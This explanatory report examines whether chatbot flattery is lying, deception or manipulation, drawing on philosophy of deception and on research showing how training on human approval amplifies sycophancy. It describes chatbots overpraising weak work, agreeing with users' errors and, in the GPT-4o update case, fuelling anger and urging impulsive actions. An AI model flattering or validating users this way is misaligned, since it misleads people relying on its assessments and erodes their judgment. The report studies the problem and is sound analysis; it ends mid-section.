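# Flattery by AI systems: manipulation, deception or both

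## Flattery, lying, deception and manipulation, and how chatbots come to flatter

Flattery is praise that a speaker gives to please the hearer or to win favour. Chatbots, computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, flatter their users by calling weak essays insightful, going along with bad plans and congratulating people on asking good questions. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as a fault, and they have mostly studied it as a failure of accuracy. But inaccuracy may not be the problem, because a compliment can be true and still be flattery, and it can please someone who does not believe it. It is therefore unclear whether flattery is wrong and, if it is, whether it is a lie, some wider form of deception, or manipulation.

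### The terms

Philosophers distinguish flattery, lying, deception and manipulation more carefully than everyday speech does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition of lying: making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A husband who finds his wife's new dress ugly but answers "yes" when she asks whether it looks good has told a white lie. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He has lied because he believes the comrade is somewhere else, even though the comrade turns out to be there. A lie also does not have to succeed, so the husband has lied even if his wife does not believe him.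 Some philosophers, including Roy Sorensen, do not require an intention to deceive. They count any assertion the speaker does not believe as a lie, even a brazen one that could fool nobody.

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An attempt that fails to mislead is therefore not deception. A true statement can deceive. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call her answer a palter. Silence can also deceive, and some wider definitions include keeping a person from learning something true, as when someone hides a page of the newspaper. Others include speakers who have no opinion on whether what they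 say is true, such as someone who assures a friend that a bridge is safe without having any idea whether it is. Both extensions matter for chatbots, which can leave out bad news and may have no opinions at all.

Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers dispute the exact definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the usual view that it is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Common examples are guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and charming someone into wanting to please. A mother who sighs that she will just spend Sunday on her own may get her son to visit without giving him a reason or saying anything untrue. Roughly, manipulation works through a flaw or weakness in how the target makes decisions.

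The definition of flattery at the start of this report depends on the speaker's aim. A shop assistant who wants a sale and says that a jacket could have been made for the customer is flattering him, even if the jacket fits perfectly. Not everyone would use the word so broadly. The philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) hold that a flatterer uses a compliment to endear himself to someone who does not know it is phony, and that flattery is to compliments what lying is to assertions. *Alignment Without Understanding*, by the communication researchers Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), puts flattery next to deception but outside it, because a flatterer can rely on accurate statements that he inflates or selects. Starting from the broad definition avoids settling that disagreement in advance.

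Flattery is one way to get oneself liked. The social psychologist Edward Jones studied it alongside other such tactics as ingratiation, which he defined in his 1964 book as strategic and illicit behaviour that aims to make one particular person find one attractive. The tactics include praising the target (other-enhancement), agreeing with the target (opinion conformity), presenting oneself well, and doing favours. A new employee who praises the manager's slides, seconds her proposals and fetches her coffee has used three of them.

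AI researchers prefer the word sycophancy, which they use for a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or their work deserve. For example, a chatbot correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when the user replies that it is surely Sydney, the chatbot apologizes and agrees. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and recounts that in ancient Athens it referred to people who exploited false accusations for personal gain. Batzner and colleagues object that the word assumes human motives, and they suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that do not ask how people perceive the answers.

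The term also lumps together two of Jones's tactics, praise and agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can disagree with a user while praising her too much, or agree without praising her at all. Most published measurements are of agreement, so they bear on flattery only indirectly.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot can come to flatter users without anyone programming it to. It begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further on sample answers of the kind they want. Next, they use reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developers score them using a set of reward signals, and they adjust the model to make answers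 like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Much of the scoring is based on human preferences. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to these choices so that it can score new answers without further human input. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the chance that people pick one answer over another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

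The effect of this training depends on whether pleasing answers score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for an idealised case. After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers.

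Training can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong habit in a chatbot. Suppose that a chatbot can answer a hopeful poet only with flattery or frank criticism, and that raters pick the flattering answer 60 times in 100. The formula for d then puts flattery about 0.41 ahead in score. If the model flattered in 20% of its answers before training, a gentle push (β = 1) raises that to 27%. The share rises to 65% with β = 5 and 94% with β = 10, even though raters still pick the frank answer 40 times in 100.

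Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model would have given anyway, those that show it have a higher average e^(βr) than those that don't. Training therefore has little flattery to amplify in a model that almost never flatters to begin with. Flattery also may not increase when raters prefer the pleasing answer in a bare majority of cases, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences.

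To see how often the condition holds, the same researchers took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers drew more candidate answers and kept only the top scorer, agreement with the user's error rose on those questions and fell on the rest, so selection favoured honesty on most questions. The mathematics applies equally to praise, but the researchers did not measure how reward models score it.

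Early evidence suggested that raters like pleasing answers a fair amount. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices by 23 features and tested which features predicted the answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive, though truthfulness also helped.

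A larger study from Meta suggests a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three collections of human judgments by how far each sided with the user. In the collection gathered from crowdworkers by the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in a collection that sampled annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the validating answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country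 annotators leaned slightly against it.

Whether models learn to flatter therefore depends not only on people liking flattery, but also on who does the rating and what they think their job is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even from data in which the agreement was mostly deserved. They found two sources of pressure besides human raters. One is the AI models that developers increasingly use as judges. When the researchers told such a judge to stress values like supportiveness and empathy, a small model trained on its grades agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with those values played down. The other is information about the user. Putting a user profile before the question added about 7 points across 14 models. None of these effects is large, but the arithmetic above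 is a reason not to dismiss small ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, which OpenAI described itself, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday the company could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

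OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Before the launch, the model had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave the users' reaction more weight and launched the update.

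Users' approval was thus used twice, once to shape the model and once to decide that it was ready. The company presented its account as an early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of other changes made at the same time. The case illustrates the mechanism well but does not prove that the ratings were to blame.

Models released since then still flatter. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the praise in each answer with what the user's contribution deserved, given the user's expected ability. It is fine to praise a small child for adding 5 and 5, for example, but not a mathematics professor. They found too much praise in 12.0% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates varied by subject. Claude overpraised in 0.3% of answers on chemistry and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4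 reached 53.9%. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised Qwen's rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. How much praise is too much is partly a matter of taste, and two schoolteachers with decades of experience agreed only moderately when they judged the answers.

In a wider survey, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, covering models up to September 2026. Each message came from a user who was leaning one way on a decision. On average, each model agreed with the users and flattered them. There has been no significant trend in flattery, up or down, since 2024.

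### Four replies to a short story

In these tests, chatbots overpraised more often when there was no answer key and when the user asked for a verdict. The tests did not include fiction, but both conditions hold when a writer asks a chatbot for its opinion of her work. Suppose she shows it a short story about two sisters clearing out their mother's house. The dialogue is good, but the plot is broken, because the sisters spend the whole story quarrelling over a letter that does not arrive until the last page. She is thinking of sending the story to a magazine.

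Reply A calls the story brilliant from beginning to end. Reply B accurately praises the dialogue but does not mention the plot, because praise for the dialogue will please the writer. Reply C is warm but nearly empty, telling her only how lovely it is that she writes and what a pleasure the story was to read. Reply D is identical to reply C, but this time the writer knows that the chatbot praises everyone.

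Each reply raises three questions: whether it contains anything false, whether the writer ends up with a false belief, and whether it affects her feelings or actions regardless. She might feel proud, warm to the chatbot, come back the next day or send the story to the magazine.

| Reply | Anything false said? | False belief as a result? | Writer moved anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false praise | Yes, about the plot | Yes, if she takes it at face value | Perhaps, by pleasure as well as by belief |
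| B: selective true praise | No | Perhaps, if she takes silence about the plot for approval | Perhaps, by praise that she has earned |
| C: empty warmth | Hardly anything that could be false | Perhaps about the chatbot's interest in her, less likely about the story | Perhaps, by the warmth alone |
| D: empty warmth, seen through | The same as in C | No, since she discounts the praise | Perhaps, in spite of what she knows |

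A human critic who gave reply A while thinking the plot was a mess would be lying. It is harder to say whether a chatbot is lying, because the standard definition of a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so we would first have to establish what the chatbot believes. Reply B resembles Mary's answer about Valentino, but Mary meant John to draw the wrong conclusion, and it is less clear that anyone means the writer to draw hers. Reply C says little that can be checked against the facts. Reply D does not deceive the writer, but she may still enjoy it and submit another story.

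## The view that flattery is a kind of deception

One view is that flattery is wrong because it deceives people. The flatterer presents his praise as his honest opinion when he is giving it for another reason, and the hearer believes him. Eylon and Heyd defend this view in detail in *Flattery* (2008), although they think it leaves out most of what makes flattery bad.

### Counterfeit compliments

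Eylon and Heyd describe flattery as excessive praise that a speaker gives so that the hearer will view him favourably. The praise may be exaggerated or just out of place. Someone who lists a scholar's degrees and awards while introducing her public lecture is doing his job, but if he does the same at a private dinner party, he is flattering her.

On this view, flattery is like bribery, with praise in place of money. Both parties to a bribe usually know it is a deal, and the money keeps its value afterwards. But people value compliments only as long as they seem honest, so flattery succeeds only if the flatterer hides that he is offering praise in exchange for something and the hearer believes the compliment is honest.

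The comparison with lying rests on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument that assertion has a built-in rule that you should assert only what you know. A liar breaks this rule while his hearers assume he is following it. Eylon and Heyd think compliments have a similar rule, that you should not give them for an ulterior motive. A flatterer breaks that rule and, like the liar, relies on his hearer to assume he is following it. So a false compliment need not be flattery. A husband who praises his wife's ugly dress to spare her feelings has lied to her, but on their account he may only have been tactful.

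It also follows that a true compliment can be flattery. Suppose a flatterer is a good judge of fiction and tells a writer, correctly, that her story is good. Eylon and Heyd hold that she still does not learn from him that it is good. His praise is true only by luck, since he spoke because he wanted something from her and would have praised a bad story just as readily if that had been useful.

### How much a flatterer's praise is worth

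Suppose 100 writers each send a story to the same reader, and 20 of the stories are good. A writer who knows nothing else should put the chance that hers is good at 20%. The reader praises 95 of the stories without regard to their quality, so on average he praises 19 of the 20 good ones and 76 of the 80 weak ones. The chance that a praised story is good is therefore 19/95, which is still 20%, so his praise should not change a writer's estimate. The praise is true of the 19 good stories, but their writers cannot tell from it that their stories are good.

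A reader with slightly better judgment might praise all 20 good stories and 75 of the 80 weak ones. His praise should raise the estimated chance that a story is good from 20% to 21%, and no reader who praises 95 of the 100 stories can raise it further. Praise from a stricter critic, who praised 18 of the good stories and 8 of the weak ones, would raise it to 69%.

| Reader | Good stories praised (of 20) | Weak stories praised (of 80) | Chance that a praised story is good |
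|---|---|---|---|
| Praises 95 regardless of quality | 19 | 76 | 19/95 = 20% |
| Praises 95 with slight judgment | 20 | 75 | 20/95 = 21% |
| Strict critic | 18 | 8 | 18/26 = 69% |

The limit comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on evidence. The chance that a story is good, given that the reader praised it, equals the earlier chance multiplied by the share of good stories he praises and divided by the share of all stories he praises. The share of good stories he praises cannot exceed 1, so praise from someone who praises 95% of everything can multiply an estimate by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. His silence may be more informative, since the five writers who get no praise in the table's second row can be certain that their stories are weak.

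Some older language models did little better than the first reader. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) took 326 very short stories and made three damaged versions of each: one with two sentences swapped, one with a sentence deleted, and one translated into German and back ten times. They asked eight models for feedback and told them to call the text perfect if they found no problems. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, and the share was about the same among the stories that each of two versions of the model Bloomz judged perfect. GPT-3.5 called the story perfect in 43% of its answers, and 29% of those stories were undamaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in only 7% of its answers, and 52% of those stories were undamaged.

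More recent chatbots adjust their praise to what the user has done, but only slightly. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted exchanges into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved, on a scale fitted to human judgments. Deserved praise rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, from 0.04 to 8.12. GPT-5.4's praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87, and three other models showed a similarly narrow range. GPT-5.4 gave the least deserving users about ten times as much praise as they deserved, and the most deserving less than a quarter. Its praise is still some evidence of quality, since better work gets more of it, but to use that evidence a writer would have to know how much the model praises other people.

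The argument's weak point is its assumption that a flatterer would have paid a false compliment just as readily, which is not true of all flatterers. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes a person who needs a colleague's help, knows that she is very sensitive to flattery, and flatters her at every opportunity, but only about things he really finds good. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception. Such a person might find something to like in 95 stories out of 100. A writer would then learn almost nothing about her story as a whole from the mere fact that he said something nice, but if he praised her dialogue, she would have good reason to think that he liked it.

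Praise can also be poor evidence without being deceptive. An incompetent critic who sincerely admires 95 stories in 100 deceives no one, but his praise is as uninformative as a flatterer's. Some of the models that praised damaged stories may likewise have failed to detect the damage. When a flatterer praises a story that happens to be good, the writer who believes him forms a true belief about the story. If he has deceived her, it must be about himself, by making her think he is giving his honest opinion for its own sake.

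### Two kinds of flatterer

Eylon and Heyd distinguish two types of flatterer: the manipulative, whom they compare to a snake, and the obsequious, whom they compare to a dog. The manipulative flatterer wants a particular benefit, such as a higher grade or a promotion. He flatters deliberately, studying the other person's vanity and making the compliment sound well founded. People who notice the flattery tend to be indignant, partly because he may get something others deserved more.

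The obsequious flatterer wants attention and friendship from someone above him. He is partly sincere, and he may deceive himself about his motives. Onlookers are more likely to feel distaste or pity than indignation. He also defeats his own purpose, because he hopes to turn an unequal relationship into a friendship by behaving like an inferior. Eylon and Heyd regard the cynical and obsequious types as ends of a scale, and they think even cynical flatterers become obsequious once flattery is a habit.

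If flattery were bad only because it is deceptive, its badness would depend on how much harm the false belief did, as in a fraud. Eylon and Heyd find this inadequate because a fraud damages its victim's interests, whereas flattery can corrupt her character. People reasonably care about the opinions of competent and friendly people, which makes them vulnerable to flattery. The flatterer offers a pleasant imitation of honest esteem, and a person who comes to depend on it stops assessing her own merits. Eylon and Heyd, who take this idea from Plato, call her susceptibility "the vice of a virtue".

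Eylon and Heyd support the point by comparing how people feel afterwards. Someone who finds out that she fell for a fraud feels stupid or angry, but if she finds out that flattery impressed her, she feels embarrassed and ashamed, presumably because she played a part in it by wanting the praise too much to ask why she was getting it. For this reason, they blame both people for giving up their self-respect, the flatterer to win favour and the hearer by relying on his praise.

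This account of the harm is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that flattery is deception. A person could come to depend on praise she knows is hollow, much as people keep other habits they think little of. She would then suffer the loss of self-respect that Eylon and Heyd consider most important, without having been deceived.

Their two types also do not fit chatbots well. Eylon and Heyd think that people normally flatter their superiors. Teachers can compliment their students but cannot normally be said to flatter them. A chatbot is a kind of servant, but when a writer asks it to judge her story, it has the teacher's role. It is also unclear whether a chatbot wants anything from the writer, whereas the snake and the dog both want something from the person they flatter.

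### Hearers who see through flattery and enjoy it

People sometimes enjoy compliments they know are insincere, which is a problem for the view that flattery works only on those it deceives. Eylon and Heyd treat such cases as exceptions that depend on the normal kind of flattery. A ruler may know that a courtier wants something and still be pleased, because the attempt confirms that he is powerful and that others need him. They quote George Bernard Shaw: "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." The ruler's pleasure then comes from a true belief about his position, and it is the courtier who is deceived, because he thinks the compliment itself pleased the ruler.

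Eylon and Heyd offer two more explanations. The hearer may detect some honest admiration behind the exaggeration and enjoy that, or she may not have seen through the flattery as completely as she thinks. They believe that people tend to suppress information that casts doubt on their admirers' sincerity, so someone can know in her heart that praise has the wrong motive and still enjoy it. A flatterer can even exploit a person's pride in resisting flattery. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, the conspirator Decius says that when he tells Caesar that Caesar hates flatterers, Caesar agrees, "being then most flattered".

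These explanations work well for rulers and bosses, but less well for a writer who knows that her chatbot praises everyone. She cannot conclude that it thinks her worth flattering, since it has not singled her out, and there may be no admiration behind its words for her to detect. The remaining explanation is that she is fooling herself, which will be true of some users. Experiments are needed to find out whether praise still affects people who are not fooling themselves.

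### Hidden motives

The philosopher Radim Bělohrad has defended a more general claim, that all manipulation is deceptive. If he is right, a flatterer who manipulates someone also deceives her, even if every word of his praise is true. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, reconstructs the argument as two premises:

1. All manipulators hide their true intentions.
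2. Hiding them gives the other person a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind, and this is deception.

In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bělohrad writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". For example, a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket could have been made for him. The customer thinks that the assistant is giving him advice, when the assistant is trying to make a sale. The jacket does fit, so he has no false belief about the jacket itself. Eylon and Heyd's account requires a false belief like the one he has about the assistant's intentions.

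The first premise has obvious counterexamples, such as the Encyclopedia's case of a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone without hiding what she wants. Bělohrad accepts that people sometimes see through manipulation, but he thinks the test is whether the manipulator could state her intentions openly. Flattery seems to support him, since few compliments would work if the speaker first said "I am saying this so that you will buy the jacket". Cohen still rejects the premise because he thinks some manipulation, including flattery, works without being hidden from its target.

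Cohen's reply to the second premise matters more here because it applies even when the flatterer hides his motive. He distinguishes deceiving people from withholding information from them. A shopper who does not tell the seller why she wants a vase, for example, has not deceived him. Following the philosopher Thomas Carson, Cohen holds that withholding information is deceptive only when there is a "clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" that the speaker will provide it. Speakers vouch for the truth of what they say, and perhaps of what they imply, but not normally for their reasons for saying it. Cohen thinks that a general duty to disclose motives would violate people's privacy and, with it, their dignity.

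He illustrates this with a case about two neighbours. Isaac has largely recovered from a stroke, but a remaining disability makes him feel worthless. Nicole needs a shelf and is about to go to her favourite shop when she remembers that Isaac used to be proud of his carpentry. She knows that he is fond of her. She knocks on his door instead, tells him that she really needs a new shelf, and starts to say what she remembers about him. Before she can finish, Isaac suggests that they take measurements. He thinks that she came for his help, when her aim was to help him.

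According to Cohen, Nicole manipulates Isaac by appealing to his vanity, his affection for her and his wish to rescue a woman. She also expects him to misunderstand her purpose. Cohen nevertheless denies that she deceives him, because she truthfully told him that she needed a shelf, and neighbours do not expect each other to announce their kind intentions. If they did, it would be much harder to help people without hurting their pride.

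Most readers will probably agree that Nicole did nothing wrong, but she may still have deceived Isaac. Cohen himself says that she intentionally gave Isaac a false belief about her intention, which is all that the traditional definition of deception requires. His verdict depends on a narrower definition, under which deception must also betray a trust that the speaker has invited. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a response to an earlier paper of Cohen's, argues that his definition excludes clear cases of deception and proposes one based on evidence instead. Nicole's kindness may also be influencing our judgment. If she had only wanted a free shelf, the same words would look more like a trick, although Cohen's point about privacy would apply just as well.

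### What a chatbot's users expect

Even on Cohen's narrower definition, flattery by a chatbot may often count as deception, because the conditions he borrows from Carson can apply to a chatbot when they do not apply to a neighbour. Isaac did not ask Nicole to assess his carpentry, whereas the writer with the story about the two sisters did ask for an opinion, and she will use it to decide whether to send the story to a magazine. She expects to hear about serious faults, as she would from an editor.

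She may be owed two kinds of information. The case is much stronger for information about the story, such as the fact that the plot does not work. If she has clearly asked for an assessment and the chatbot leaves this out, the omission is deceptive by Carson's standard. The other kind is about the chatbot, such as the fact that training on users' approval has made it inclined to please. Few users would expect a chatbot to volunteer this mid-conversation, but they may well assume that no such inclination affects its answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that people generally do not perceive praise from AI as strategically motivated.

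Cohen's reason for excusing silence about motives is also weaker for a chatbot. He wants to protect people from having to expose their inner lives. An AI company's choice of reward signals is not part of anyone's inner life, and the company could describe it to users without loss of dignity. The company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but those are not the reasons Cohen gives.

On the other hand, not everyone who asks for an opinion wants one. In *Some Notes on Flattery*, Wittig suggests that if someone bakes a cake for a person and asks whether he likes it, a white lie in reply may not really count as deception, since the baker has implicitly agreed to it by asking. Some writers who show a story to a chatbot are in the baker's position, but others use the same words to ask for criticism. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the question "What do you think?" may lead models to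 overpraise more often because they treat it as a request for reassurance. A writer who wanted criticism has not agreed to a white lie and has no reason to suspect one.

Expectations can also change. If a company told its users plainly and repeatedly that its chatbot praises everyone, they would stop expecting impartial praise, and its compliments would mislead fewer of them. Those users would be in the same position as the writer who gets reply D.

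### The four replies as deception

To apply this view to the four replies, we can first imagine that they come from a human reader who wants the writer to like him. Reply A, which calls the whole story brilliant, is then the easiest to classify. The reader lies about the plot and misrepresents his reason for speaking. Eylon and Heyd, Bělohrad and Cohen would all call the reply deceptive.

They would disagree about reply B, which truthfully praises the dialogue and says nothing about the plot. Eylon and Heyd would call the praise counterfeit, though true, because of the motive behind it. Bělohrad would agree that the hidden motive makes it deceptive. Cohen would not, as long as the reader really liked the dialogue and the writer had only mentioned her story in passing. But if the writer had asked whether the story was ready to send out, Cohen would have reason to call the reply deceptive too,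 since the writer would clearly have expected to hear about the plot. The same reasoning applies when the reply comes from a chatbot, if a chatbot can deceive at all.

It is less clear that the view applies to reply C, which offers only warmth. Eylon and Heyd say that flattery contains an explicit assertion of the hearer's merit, and telling the writer how lovely it is that she writes hardly contains one. They might classify the reply as mere politeness, which they regard as a convention that people do not judge by its truth. The warmth could still give her the false impression that the speaker takes a personal interest in her. Whether that is deception again depends on the definition. Cohen discusses a drug company that makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm and so think the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. He holds that the company manipulates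 its customers without deceiving them, since a colour does not state or imply anything. A warm tone might likewise manipulate the writer without deceiving her.

Reply D, in which the writer knows that the chatbot praises everyone, is the hardest case for this view. She does not think the praise is an honest compliment, so the flattery has failed by Eylon and Heyd's standard. A defender of the view could call it attempted deception, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. This may fairly describe what a human flatterer was trying to do, but it does not explain why the reply pleases her or why she submits another story. The defender could instead say that reply D is not flattery. The objection then becomes partly a dispute about the word "flattery", but the defender must still explain how words that deceive nobody can have the effects people worry about when a chatbot flatters.

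The best defence is probably that the writer has not entirely seen through the praise. Eylon and Heyd require only that the hearer be partly unaware of what is going on, and a person can know that a chatbot praises everyone and still half believe its praise of her. This would explain many cases like reply D, but not the case of a writer who doesn't believe the praise at all, feels warmer towards the chatbot anyway and comes back the next day.

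## The view that flattery is manipulation and needs no false belief

On a rival view, flattery is a form of manipulation that often leaves people with false beliefs but does not need to. Flattery plays on the wish for approval, and praise can please a person who does not believe it. This view can easily explain why reply D still works on a writer who sees through it.

### Dan and John

Cohen illustrates the point with an example in which Dan has to solve a maths problem but feels lazy. Dan tells John that he finds the problem a bit too difficult and that John will surely figure it out in no time. John knows he has a weak spot for such remarks, and Dan has got his way like this before, but John still takes on the problem.

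Cohen gives several similar cases. A mother asks her daughter how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her, though the matter is trivial and none of the mother's business. The daughter sees what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. In another case, a couple are still discussing a camping trip when one of them calls out to the children to ask who wants to go. People call such tactics "pushing someone's buttons", and they often know when someone is pushing theirs. Cohen regards these as typical cases of manipulation. If he is right, a flatterer can manipulate a person who has no false belief about what the flatterer is doing.

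Dan's remark may contain a lie, which complicates the example. He says that the problem is too difficult for him, but he may just not want to make the effort. John does not believe him, though, and Dan could have left the claim out. "You'd do this in no time" might have worked just as well, and it might have been true.

Bělohrad would test this case by asking whether Dan could have stated his aim openly and still succeeded. Cohen replies that this test replaces the flattery with something else. If Dan only announced that he could get John to help by appealing to his pride, he would not yet have appealed to it, so we should not expect the announcement to move John. The relevant question is whether the appeal itself works on someone who understands it. Cohen also argues that some influences survive even a full explanation. There is growing evidence that placebo pills help patients even when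 doctors tell them what the pills are. This evidence supports Cohen less than it seems to, because a patient who has heard that placebos can help may expect to get better, and the pill may work through that belief.

### False content and faulty workings

If Dan does not deceive John, Cohen needs another account of what Dan does to him. Cohen had already offered one in *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), where he argues that deception and manipulation interfere with judgment at different points. Deception gives judgment false content, so the victim's judgment works properly but reaches a wrong answer, like a calculator given the wrong figures. Manipulation interferes with how judgment works, for example by fixing a person's attention on one consideration and drawing it away from others. It can lead someone astray even when all their information is correct. John knows whose problem it is and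 why Dan is asking, but Dan's remark changes how much weight John gives these facts.

The drug company with the blue tranquillizers misleads customers through its choice of colour without telling them anything false. Cohen contrasts this with Kant's example of a man who misleads people by packing his suitcase in plain view. Onlookers take packing to mean that someone is about to travel, so the man has in effect told them something false, whereas nobody takes blue to mean "stronger than the rival's orange pills". In another of Cohen's cases, a seller makes her house smell of fresh pine and gets more than the market price. The buyers saw the house as it was, and whoever buys it can keep the scent.

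One might object that the company chose blue to give people a false belief, and that this is what deceiving someone means. Cohen replies that the same definition would cover a surgeon who implanted a false belief by stimulating someone's brain, which we would not ordinarily call deception. This is a fair point about the word, but it does not settle whether the pills are more like the surgery or more like a lie. The pills also support only part of the view that flattery needs no false belief. They show that manipulation can occur without deception, but the manipulation still works through a false belief, and only cases like John's involve neither deception nor a false belief.

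Cohen also argues that people can deceive without manipulating. In his example, a passer-by asks Smith, who is grumpy, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but he wants to be left alone and an honest reply might lead to another question, so he says "No clue!" and the man walks on. Smith has lied, but according to Cohen he has not manipulated anyone, because he did not need to know anything about the passer-by or pay him any attention. A manipulator, by contrast, has to work out what moves a person and use it to give that person a part in his scheme.

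Cohen concludes from these cases that some acts are both manipulation and deception, but that neither category contains the other. The passer-by case is the less secure half of his argument. He admits that it cannot be decisive without a full theory of manipulation, and in 2018 he leaned towards treating deception as one kind of manipulation. Others still do, and he cites Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, who describe deception as covert manipulation. This disagreement matters little for flattery, because John's case depends only on the other half of Cohen's thesis, that manipulation can occur without a lie or any other deception. That could be true even if every lie were manipulative.

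Cohen suggests that misleading someone with true statements usually takes more manipulation than a plain lie does. A liar can rely on what his words mean, whereas someone who misleads with the truth has to plan how his hearer will interpret it. In the example of the story about the two sisters, reply A, which falsely praises the whole story, may therefore be less manipulative than reply B given in order to mislead. A person who gave reply B for that purpose would have to guess that the writer would hear accurate praise for her dialogue and conclude that the plot is fine. Reply A is still more manipulative than Smith's lie, because the flatterer has chosen a falsehood that the writer would love to hear.

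### Whether John was coerced

Bělohrad offers a way to keep the claim that manipulation is always deceptive. He suggests that if a person sees what someone is doing to them and still cannot resist, we should call it coercion. Only hidden influence would then count as manipulation.

Cohen answers by considering what would follow if open seduction were coercion. We do not normally blame people for what others coerce them to do, so an adulterer could clear himself by proving that someone had openly seduced him. Sex that followed from open seduction would count as rape. Cohen also imagines a wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home. He enjoys this and starts to pretend he wants to go out. She notices and decides to carry on. If open seduction were coercion, they would be coercing each other in a game both had chosen to play.

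Cohen's last example is close to flattery. Drug companies often send very attractive representatives to visit doctors and give them a lot of friendly attention. The doctors know exactly why the representatives have come. The visits presumably still increase prescriptions, since the companies keep paying for them, but it would be absurd to say that a little pleasant attention coerces a doctor. Cohen adds that people normally have more control over the outcome when they can see what someone is trying to do. If a tactic were coercive when used openly, it would therefore have to be more coercive when hidden, and hardly any manipulation would be left for Bělohrad to call deceptive.

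These arguments also apply to John. Dan has not threatened John, who can say no. If the problem were part of Dan's graded homework, John could not credibly tell the teacher that flattery had forced him to do it. Some people crave approval so much that they find praise very hard to resist, but that does not make the praise coercive. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes with a millionaire who offers another man a million dollars for his. The offer may be harder to refuse than the threat, but only the threat is coercive.

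### Flattery under rival definitions of manipulation

It does not follow that Dan manipulated John, because philosophers have defined manipulation in very different ways, and flattery meets some of the definitions more easily than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects most of these definitions in an entry by Robert Noggle, a philosopher who takes part in the dispute.

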